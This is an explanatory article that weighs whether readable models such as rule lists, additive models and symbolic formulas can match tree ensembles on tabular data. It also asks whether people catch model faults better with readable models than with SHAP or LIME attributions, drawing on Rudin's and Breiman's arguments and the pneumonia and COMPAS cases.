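# Can models with readable equations match black-box accuracy, and do people check them better?

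## What readable models, ensembles and feature attributions are

A predictive model for tabular data is a function that turns the entries in one row of a table into a prediction. The row might describe a patient, a loan applicant or an apartment, with each column holding one fact about it. The prediction is either a number, such as a price, or a class, such as "will repay". A program finds the function by fitting it to rows with known outcomes. Some of these functions are short enough to print on a page and read. Others consist of hundreds of decision trees or millions of numerical weights. People usually use a second program, which scores the inputs, to find out why such a model gave a certain answer.

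Tables suit simple models better than images and text do in one respect. As Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) note in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, a table's columns have no natural order, so swapping two loses nothing, while the pixels of a photograph mean little out of place. A model that handles each column of a table separately therefore gives up less than one that handles each pixel of a photograph separately.

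The usual case for readable models rests on two claims. The first is that a readable model can predict about as well as a black box, meaning a model whose inner workings are hidden or too large for a person to follow. The second is that people who can read a model catch more of its mistakes. Either claim could be true without the other. A formula could match the best ensemble on every benchmark while nobody at the hospital that uses it notices that one of its terms has the wrong sign. A less accurate formula might still be the better choice if doctors caught its bad predictions. Accuracy has been studied much more than checking. Anyone with a dataset can measure accuracy, but testing whether people catch mistakes requires experiments with people, which are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254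 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a study with human participants.

### Models a person can read

A readable model is small or simple enough for a person to inspect all of it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict version of this test, in which a person must be able to work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. The main families follow, roughly from most rigid to most flexible.

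**Linear and logistic regression.** Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results:

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each coefficient gives the change in the prediction when that input rises by one unit and the others stay put. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, built a model of this kind for apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. It had two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the square footage, so the whole model came to three numbers. Logistic regression handles yes-or-no outcomes by passing the same sum, call it s, through an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

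p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A positive coefficient raises the probability and a negative one lowers it. Lipton reports that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its credit models this way and cited interpretability as a reason. But coefficients are easy to misread. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

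**Small trees and rule lists.** A decision tree sends a row through a series of yes-or-no tests until the row reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds a prediction. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, fitted a four-leaf tree to American survey data on household income, with tests on the spouse's education and on the class people placed themselves in. Four sentences explain it completely. Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, write a tree as a sum over its leaves:

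f(x) = z₁·I(x in R₁) + z₂·I(x in R₂) + … + zₖ·I(x in Rₖ)

R₁ is the set of inputs that end up in leaf 1, z₁ is the prediction stored there, and I(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For any input, only one of these indicators equals 1, so a reader follows a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf. A rule list has the form "if A, predict a; otherwise, if B, predict b", and the reader stops at the first condition that holds.

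**Additive models.** A generalized additive model, or GAM, puts a curve in place of each coefficient:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome. The link function g is fixed in advance. It leaves the expected value unchanged when the outcome is a number and converts a probability to log-odds when the outcome is a class. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. People read an additive model as a set of graphs, one per input. The curves can bend, so the model can represent a risk that falls until middle age and rises afterwards, which a single coefficient could not express. An additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

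**Additive models with pair surfaces.** The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released with *InterpretML*, relaxes that limit a little. It adds surfaces for a chosen set of input pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The fitting procedure builds each curve from very small trees. It cycles through the inputs, changing each curve only slightly at a time, so that the order of the inputs does not matter. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains that curves made from trees move in steps rather than smoothly. A reader still sees one graph per input, plus a heatmap for each pair, and can calculate a prediction by hand by looking up each value on its graph or heatmap, adding the results, and undoing the link function.

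**Formulas from symbolic regression.** The methods above all start from a fixed template and fill in numbers or curves. Symbolic regression searches for the template as well. The user supplies a set of building blocks, such as addition, multiplication, logarithm and sine, and the program looks for a combination that fits the data. The result is a closed-form model, one explicit finite formula in the inputs. de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*, set this formula as a target for competing programs to rediscover from data:

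y = (0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1) / (0.2(x₁² + x₂²) + 1)

Finding the best formula is an NP-hard problem, so programs look for good ones without a guarantee of finding the best. *DeSyR* (2026) describes the common approach, genetic programming. The program keeps a population of formulas, changes some at random, swaps pieces between others and favors those that do well. PySR, a widely used package, also simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants numerically during the search. Since a longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, the search tracks size as well as error. It returns several formulas, and a person chooses one. No other candidate improves on any of these formulas in size or error without being worse in the other. The person can then read the chosen formula to see how the output changes as each variable grows.

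A model from one of these families can still be hard to read. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list, a deep tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same goes for a symbolic formula that runs over three pages.

### Tree ensembles

A tree ensemble combines many decision trees into one prediction. Two recipes dominate.

A random forest grows large trees independently and averages their predictions, or takes a majority vote when the outcome is a class. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the training rows, usually with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. It splits the sample in two, then keeps splitting each part until the groups fall below a set size. At each split, it considers only a few randomly chosen columns and picks the split that scores best by a fixed criterion.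 *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) gives the full algorithm. A single deep tree fits its own sample too closely, which makes it noisy. Averaging is meant to cancel much of that noise, according to the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024).

Gradient boosting grows trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the ones before it:

1. Start with a constant, such as the average outcome.
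2. Compare the current predictions with the true outcomes and fit a small tree that reduces the remaining error.
3. Shrink the new tree's output by a factor ν, often about 0.1, and add it to the model: Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν·fₘ(x).
4. Go back to step 2, typically some hundreds of times.

*XGBoost* (2016) describes one of the most popular versions of boosting, which adds a penalty on the complexity of the trees. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) treats forests and boosting as settings of one general algorithm, in which ν controls how much each new tree depends on the earlier ones. If ν is zero while the trees are grown, each tree is built independently of the earlier ones, and a plain average of their results gives a forest.

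Either way, the finished model is a weighted sum of trees, and each tree is a sum over leaves of the kind shown above. So a tree ensemble is a finite formula too. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026) studies it as exactly that, a finite sum of regression trees. Anyone could print the formula for a boosted ensemble, and "has an equation" cannot be what separates readable models from the rest. Size and form do the separating. A rough count for some typical cases:

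| Model | What a person would have to read |
|---|---|
| Linear regression with 2 inputs (the apartment model of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | 3 numbers |
| Decision tree with 4 leaves (the income model of Liu and colleagues) | 4 rules |
| Symbolic formula with 2 inputs (the target set by de Franca and colleagues) | 27 symbols: 14 constants and variables, 13 operations |
| EBM with 14 inputs (the size of one income dataset used by Nori and colleagues) | 14 graphs, plus one heatmap per chosen pair |
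| Boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each 6 tests deep (also from Liu and colleagues) | 32,000 rules, each with up to 6 conditions |

The last figure is 500 × 2⁶, with one rule for each leaf. Friedman and Popescu also count the partial paths that stop before reaching a leaf, so by their formula the same ensemble has 63,000 rules.

A model's form matters at least as much as its size, as the EBM shows. Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 rounds of boosting. With 14 inputs and one small tree per input per round, that comes to as many as 70,000 trees, far more than in the ensemble of 500. Yet the model reduces to 14 graphs, because each tree uses a single input, and staircases over the same input add up to one staircase. When trees that mix inputs are added together, their regions overlap and divide each other into smaller regions. In an example from Hara and Hayashi, the first five trees of an ensemble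 divide the input space into about 1,000 regions, and the number can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare how hard it is for a computer to explain the predictions of a single tree and of an ensemble. One task is to check whether a few of the inputs settle a prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A computer can do this quickly for a single tree. For trees that vote, the problem is coNP-complete even when every tree is tiny, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. With only a few trees, several kinds of explanation become quick to compute again. These results are about computers, and a person with a printout may still be unable to answer a question that a computer answers in a second. Liu and colleagues recall that Leo Breiman, who proposed random forests, graded them A+ for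 prediction and F for interpretability.

Since about 2023, ensembles have competed with tabular foundation models, large neural networks that predict on a new table without fresh training. Developers train each network once, typically on millions of artificial tables. The user then supplies the new table's labelled rows together with the rows that need predictions, and the network returns the answers in a single pass (*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, 2026). In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) generate their artificial tables from random networks of cause and effect, so their model is trained on no real data before its first use. These networks are small compared with chatbots. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports about 7.2 million parameters for TabPFN-v2 and 10.7 million for its successor, TabPFN-2.5. They are still harder to read than a forest, because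 each prediction depends on all those parameters and on the whole labelled table, so there is no separate, smaller model of the new data to read. They matter to the comparison because, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), they have overtaken boosted trees on standard benchmarks of small and medium size.

### Explanations after the fact

People can still get a post-hoc explanation of a model they cannot read by applying a separate method after training. For tabular data, the common form is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its share in one prediction. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) lists LIME and SHAP among the prominent methods.

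LIME approximates the black box near one case with a small linear model, which the user sees as a short list of inputs and their weights. SHAP gives each input a signed number, and these numbers plus a baseline (usually the average prediction) add up to the model's output for that case. For a made-up loan applicant with a predicted default risk of 30%, compared with an average of 12%, SHAP might assign +15 percentage points to existing debts, +7 to late payments and −4 to income. Averaging such scores over many cases gives a rough picture of the model as a whole.

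An EBM produces a list that looks the same, with one contribution per input, sorted by size. In an EBM, these contributions are the terms of the formula, and the model predicts by adding them up. SHAP and LIME, by contrast, are separate procedures that reduce a model of thousands of interlocking rules to a handful of numbers, which inevitably loses information. The faithfulness of such an explanation is how closely it agrees with what the model computes.

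### Three ways to check a model

"Checking" covers at least three tasks, and researchers have often measured one and drawn conclusions about another.

**Predicting the output.** A person sees an input and either the model or an explanation of it, and has to predict the model's output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls this forward simulation and specifies that the true outcome is irrelevant, so a person who correctly predicts the model's output succeeds even if that output is wrong.

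**Noticing one wrong prediction** means recognizing that it differs from the true outcome. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high, and measured how far people's own estimates departed from the model's price.

Lipton retells the standard example of finding a fault in a whole model, which comes from pneumonia care. A model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The records showed that pattern because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

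Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. In the apartment experiment, people predicted the model's output best when they could see a formula with two inputs, but people who could see a formula were also less likely to correct the model's large mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a general reason. An explanation derived from the model contains information about the model but not about the right answer. It can teach a person to reproduce the model's predictions, including its errors, but the person needs some knowledge of the subject to recognize an error. For example, someone who knows the local housing market can reject an absurd price without seeing the model.

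A person can predict a model's decisions accurately without knowing what the model relies on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict the decisions of a simulated AI from highlighted stretches of a graph. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. These people would have trouble finding a fault in the model.

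The asthma case shows how the other two tasks differ. Patients with asthma had died less often, so a doctor who compared the model's predictions with the records, one patient at a time, would have found them mostly right. The problem would arise once a hospital acted on those predictions. To foresee it, the doctor needed to look at how asthma affected the model's predictions in general and to know why those patients had survived.

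## The case for using readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop attaching explanations to black boxes and instead use models that people can read directly. Her reasons are that a separate explanation cannot fully match its model, a readable model usually loses little accuracy on tabular data, and reading a model helps its builder improve it.

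### Rudin's premises

An explanation that agrees with a black box on every possible input computes the same function, so it could replace the black box. If it is also short enough to read, the black box is unnecessary. An explanation worth keeping alongside a black box must therefore disagree with it somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, a loan applicant who receives the explanation cannot know whether their case is among the other 10%.

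An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions but misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can reproduce scores that were calculated without it. Rudin prefers to call such explanations "summaries of predictions".

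This reasoning is strong for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but weaker for a partial description. For example, the statement "With $5,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a black box. Rudin objects that such statements leave out too much. The applicant might have found it easier to get a better-paid job than to pay off the debt, but the statement covers only the debt.

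Rudin limits the accuracy claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, where, after preprocessing, logistic regression and rule lists often predict about as well as random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Changing the settings of one algorithm often affects accuracy more than switching to another. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models predicted just as well, and an additive model from Rudin's own team won a prize. Rudin also argues that academic publishing makes the accuracy gaps look larger than they are, because authors have an incentive to tune their own method carefully and its rivals badly. Authors who promote readable models have the same incentive.

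The third premise comes from work on New York City's electrical grid, where Rudin's team had to predict manhole fires and explosions. The data included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and nineteenth-century cable records. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. But the team could show a logistic regression to the power engineers, whose comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions about how the records arose. Rudin says this improved performance significantly, but gives no figure. Cleaner data can help any kind of model, so this example supports reading a model during development more than it supports deploying a readable one. It also shows no loss of accuracy from using logistic regression, since Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that boosting never beat it on this problem,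 whatever the team tried.

### A short rule list against a proprietary score

Rudin's standard example of a replacement for a black box is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
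4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by minimizing this quantity:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS uses theorems to rule out large parts of the search space, so it can prove that no other rule list scores better on this measure. This took under a minute on the data used to build this model, which came from Broward County, Florida.

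Rudin reports that the rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on those data. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person, and clerks sometimes mistype them. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. The rule list needs only age, sex and the number of prior offenses. A judge can also easily see that the rule list does not use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS does not use it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

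COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as readable if the company published it. The three rules' match with COMPAS therefore shows that secrecy did not improve accuracy in Broward County, but it does not show that they match the best ensemble anyone could train. For evidence on that broader question, Rudin cites other studies in which readable and standard methods predicted recidivism about equally well.

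Rudin uses the example to argue that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker policy would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Rudin concedes that readable models can be hard to build. Finding the best small model is a hard computational problem, a subject expert has to decide what "readable" means in that field, and many organizations have no analysts with the training.

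### Why an accurate simple model might exist

None of this explains why a small model should be able to keep up with a large one. Rudin's answer starts from the Rashomon effect, which Leo Breiman named after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Many datasets admit many different models that fit about equally well. The Rashomon set collects them:

all models f in a class F with L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

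L is the error on the training data, "best" is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% loss in accuracy as a typical tolerance. The informal argument is that a large and varied set of good models probably includes a simple one.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, prove several theorems about when a simple model can nearly match the best model in a larger class, each with a condition attached. One theorem assumes that a simpler class within the large class contains a model whose error on new data is within γ of the large class's lowest. Then, with high probability, the lowest training error in the simpler class exceeds the large class's lowest error on new data by at most γ plus a margin that shrinks as the dataset grows. Nobody can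 check the assumption, because it concerns data nobody has seen.

Another theorem treats the simple models as a random draw from the large class. If the large class holds 100,000 models and 1% of them are good, drawing 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. The three authors call this setup artificial, since nobody chooses readable models at random.

The most general theorem assumes that a small change in a model causes only a small change in its loss, and that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the number of separate balls of radius δ that fit inside it. A larger set holds more balls, so the guaranteed number of simple models is higher.

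The conclusion depends mostly on the second condition. If a simple model lies within distance δ of the best complex one, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the simple model's loss is at most Kδ higher. This holds however many other good models exist, so the bound's usefulness depends on how small δ can be for a model that people can read. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list known results on how well simple functions approximate complex ones. For step functions with N pieces and d inputs, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten inputs, halving that bound takes 1,024 times as many pieces, which is too many for anyone to read. The error may be smaller on real data, but the theorem does not establish that.

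Semenova and colleagues say that they only conjecture that real datasets meet the conditions. Their evidence comes from 38 public classification datasets. For each one, they estimated the size of the Rashomon set by sampling 250,000 decision trees per fold of the data, then trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees. Whenever the set was large, the five performed within about 5% of each other, but they sometimes performed alike when the set was small too. A 5% difference is large for this purpose, because people choosing between a formula and an ensemble often argue over one or two percentage points.

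Later work asks why Rashomon sets are so often large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace it to noise, meaning outcomes that the inputs do not fully determine, such as whether a released prisoner will find a job. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. Take a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and flip 20% of the outcomes at random. It is now wrong 26% of the time, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. The paper proves the general result for several kinds of noise.
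2. More variable losses make results on training data a worse guide to results on new data. Here the proof concerns an upper limit on the gap, which can rise without the gap itself rising.
3. An analyst sees the gap during validation and switches to simpler models. In experiments, adding noise led cross-validation to choose shallower trees and, for boosting, fewer of them.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models comes close to the best. The paper proves this for fully grown trees on yes-or-no inputs, under assumptions about the leaves and about uninformative inputs. Calculations on 19 datasets agree.

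Semenova and colleagues prove directly that noisier inputs lead to a larger share of good models for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. They acknowledge that the link rests mostly on experiments elsewhere. A simpler model can also still be unreadable. An analyst who cuts a boosted ensemble from 500 trees to 200 has followed the third step but still cannot read the result. The fourth step compares each model with the best in its own class, so it cannot show that small trees match an ensemble.

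*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) focuses the argument particularly on noisy tabular data. In a 2025 paper, Rudin states two conditions for it: enough noise to produce many good models, and a simple class that can approximate the complex one well. She excludes images and language because they have little of this noise; a picture of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. She counts a model as "simple" if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes additive models and small trees that a program has optimized as a whole. Rudin suggests that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he was thinking of linear models and of trees grown one split at a time. She also says that complex neural networks cannot make progress on many noisy problems. The recent success of tabular foundation models casts doubt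 on that claim, at least for the tables in standard benchmarks.

### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the asthma case. It began in the mid-1990s, when a project across several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

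The project was also testing a program that learned rules. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the program learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real because hospitals admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

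If the rule learner had found this pattern, the neural networks surely had too. The team knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma input or retraining without the asthma patients, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive care and so have looked safe. The team used logistic regression instead. It was clearly less accurate and had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct that pattern by changing one coefficient.

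Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, 46 inputs and a death rate of 10.86%. They fitted an additive model with 46 curves and ten pair surfaces, which has the same form as an EBM. They also fitted models to a much larger dataset, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The AUCs on held-out patients were:

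| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pair surfaces | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The comparison leaves out the old neural networks. The pneumonia test set included 4,352 patients, of whom perhaps 470 died, so differences of a few thousandths are too small to rank the models. Still, the additive models did not perform noticeably worse than the ensembles.

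The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, but this time the researchers could see the effect in a graph. They could also see effects that nobody had questioned in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to protect patients too, probably because patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers checked, they found no patients with a recorded rate in that range, because the dataset coded normal rates as zero.

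An expert can repair the asthma term by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The researchers center every term on zero, so deleting one does not bias the predictions up or down. Whether the term needs repair depends on the model's use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original model is right for a health insurer, who wants to know what happens to patients under the care they usually get, but dangerous for a doctor deciding how much care to give.

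The readmission model is much harder to read because it has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues present only the six largest contributions for each of three patients, so a doctor who sees only such a list has read just a small part of the model.

### Would feature attributions have found the asthma problem?

Nobody in the pneumonia story tried to find the fault with feature attributions. LIME and SHAP did not exist in the 1990s, and the 2015 paper compares models on accuracy alone. An attribution method would quite likely have exposed the asthma pattern in a boosted ensemble. Asthma is a single yes-or-no input, and if it lowered the predicted risk for most patients who had it, its attribution scores for those patients would have been negative. Rudin concedes that even an explanation added afterwards would have revealed a similar fault, in which a neural network for chest x-rays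 had picked up on the word "portable", a sign of the type of machine.

Defenders of readable models have two better replies. One is that a person can inspect the whole model. Caruana asks what other bad patterns the neural network had learned that the rule learner missed. Someone who has gone through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model has seen everything it can do with its inputs, whereas a check of attributions for 500 patients may miss a fault that affects a small group.

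An additive model is also easier to repair. In an ensemble, the tests on asthma are scattered through many trees and mixed with tests on other inputs, so the builder can't just delete one term. The builder can drop the asthma column and retrain, but other inputs that correlate with asthma may then take over part of its effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining changes the curves for the remaining inputs. Editing a finished additive model leaves those curves unchanged.

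Neither reply shows that people who read models find more faults. The researchers who found these faults were studying their own models, and by 2015 they knew to look at asthma. The faults involving chest pain and lung disease are better evidence, since the earlier project had missed them, but a few discoveries by experts don't show how often people who read models find faults.

The case therefore depends on claims that researchers can test separately. If readable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes, the gap should stay small across many tables and against well-tuned ensembles, including on tables that advocates of readable models didn't choose. The curves of an additive model need less testing for exactness, because the model makes its predictions by adding up their values. But when two inputs carry much the same information, different curves can produce nearly the same predictions,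 so a curve can describe the model exactly and still mislead a reader about the world. Testing whether people check readable models better requires an experiment that the pneumonia researchers never ran. Researchers would plant known faults in a dataset, give some doctors the curves of an additive model and others the attributions for an ensemble trained on the same data, and count the faults that each group finds.

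## The case for explaining ensembles afterwards, and the doubts about both

Many statisticians and engineers disagree with Rudin and would fit the most accurate model available, usually a tree ensemble, then use separate tools to find out what it has learned. In their view, a readable model that predicts less well is easy to understand but misrepresents the process it is meant to describe. A third group doubts that either side has defined what a readable model or an explanation should achieve, or shown that people benefit from one.

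### Breiman's argument from accuracy

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) argued that his fellow statisticians relied too much on simple equations. Nature turns inputs into outcomes by an unknown and probably complicated process, and a model resembles that process only as far as it predicts the outcomes. People who interpret a model that predicts badly may therefore learn little about nature. Breiman wrote that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." He argued that accuracy generally requires complexity, and that the soundest course is to get the accuracy first and look for the reasons afterwards.

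Breiman's main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 inputs per patient. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression and 12.3% for a random forest. The most important inputs also differed between the two models. Inputs 7 and 11 had the largest standardized coefficients in the regression, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone.

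To find out which inputs the forest used, Breiman shuffled the values of one input at a time among patients held out of training and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for inputs 12 and 17. A forest given either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and adding the other did not help, because the two were highly correlated. An analyst who relied on the regression's coefficients would have missed their importance and picked the wrong inputs.

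The example is small, since the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% is about eight patients. It also gives some support to readable formulas, because logistic regression on input 12 alone, a formula with two numbers, had an error rate of 15.7% and beat the formula with all 19 inputs. The forest still misclassified about five fewer patients than the short formula, but much of its value lay in showing which input to use, and an analyst could then deploy the short formula.

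Breiman's broader evidence comes from comparing forests with single trees on ten datasets. The forest cut the error from 17.1% to 6.2% on handwritten digits, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. This fits Rudin's view that complexity helps when the inputs almost determine the answer, but not much when outcomes are noisy. A dataset on types of glass fits it less well, because the forest's error was still high, at 22.0%, but well below the single tree's 30.4%. Rudin answers that there may have been a more accurate small tree that Breiman's method could not find.

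In one of several replies printed with Breiman's paper, Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), described an additive model with 27 inputs and 162 weights that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Adding interactions between inputs did not improve his model. Breiman answered that the company's methods were an exception, and Rudin has since argued that they are the norm, but one dataset cannot settle the disagreement.

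Breiman also described a money-management firm that picked stocks with large neural networks. The head of the group explained the networks to clients by showing them small decision trees fitted to the networks' inputs and outputs. "Keeps them happy!" he said. Breiman offered this as a sign that interpretability is a secondary goal that a firm can work around. Rudin could use the same story as a warning, since the trees the clients saw did not pick their stocks.

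A harder problem for Breiman is the Rashomon effect, which the same paper introduced. If many models predict equally well but rely on different inputs, we cannot tell from their accuracy which one describes nature. Hoadley made a similar point about importance scores, noting that one accurate black box may depend heavily on an input that another, equally accurate, leaves out. Breiman's remedy was to average over many competing models, as a forest does. On a database of toxic and nontoxic chemicals, averaging many four-input logistic regressions gave more accurate and more stable results than using one. But the importance scores still describe only the averaged model, which can rely on an input that does not cause the outcome.

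### Exact attributions for trees

Breiman's shuffling test gives one score per input for the whole forest. A doctor or loan officer usually wants to know about one person. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, presented a fast way to compute exact SHAP values for tree ensembles. The score for input j is

φⱼ = average over all orderings of [v(S and j) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs that come before j in the ordering, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known.

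Suppose a model predicts an 80% risk for patients who have both diabetes and high blood pressure and 0% for everyone else. Half of all patients have each condition, independently, so the average prediction is 20%. For a patient with both, revealing the diabetes first raises the expected prediction from 20% to 40%, and revealing the blood pressure then raises it to 80%. Diabetes therefore gets 20 points and blood pressure 40. In the other order, these scores are swapped. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each condition 30 points, which together with the 20% average add up to the 80% prediction. An older method for trees used only the order in which the tree ran its tests, so it would give one condition 20 points and the other 40, although both matter equally.

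Exact scores are hard to compute because there are so many possible sets S. One of the datasets that Lundberg and colleagues used has 79 inputs, which makes about 6 × 10²³ sets. General-purpose methods therefore estimate the scores from samples, and repeated runs can give different answers. The new algorithm uses the structure of the trees to compute the exact values in a manageable time. The scores add up to the prediction and are also consistent, which means that if someone changes the model so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, its score cannot fall. Shapley values, the game-theory quantity behind SHAP, are the only way to divide a prediction into one score per input that has both of these properties and a third, minor one.

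"Exact" here refers only to the value of φⱼ, and the scores do not capture everything the model does. In the example, a reader cannot tell from the two scores of 30 that neither condition raises the risk by itself. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that a single score per input mixes separate and joint effects, and they offer a second set of scores for pairs. Their software can also define v(S) in two ways, one of which treats the inputs as independent, so an analyst has to choose which definition to use.

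Lundberg and colleagues go further and argue that boosted trees can be more interpretable than a linear model. They simulated deaths that depended only on age and body mass index, and gradually bent the relationship with body mass index from a straight line into a curve. As the bend grew, the linear model began to put weight on inputs that had no effect, even where the two models were equally accurate on test data. A readable model can therefore mislead its reader if it has the wrong shape. This result does not count against additive models, which can fit the curve and which the paper did not test.

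The paper also argues that explanations of many individual predictions can together show how the whole model behaves. Its model of death risk in American adults has 6,765 trees of up to 16 leaves each, far too many to read. For each input, the researchers plotted one dot per person, positioned by its SHAP value. The plots showed rare inputs with large effects, which an average would have hidden. They also showed that a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can inspect an ensemble, although the plots cover only the people in the dataset.

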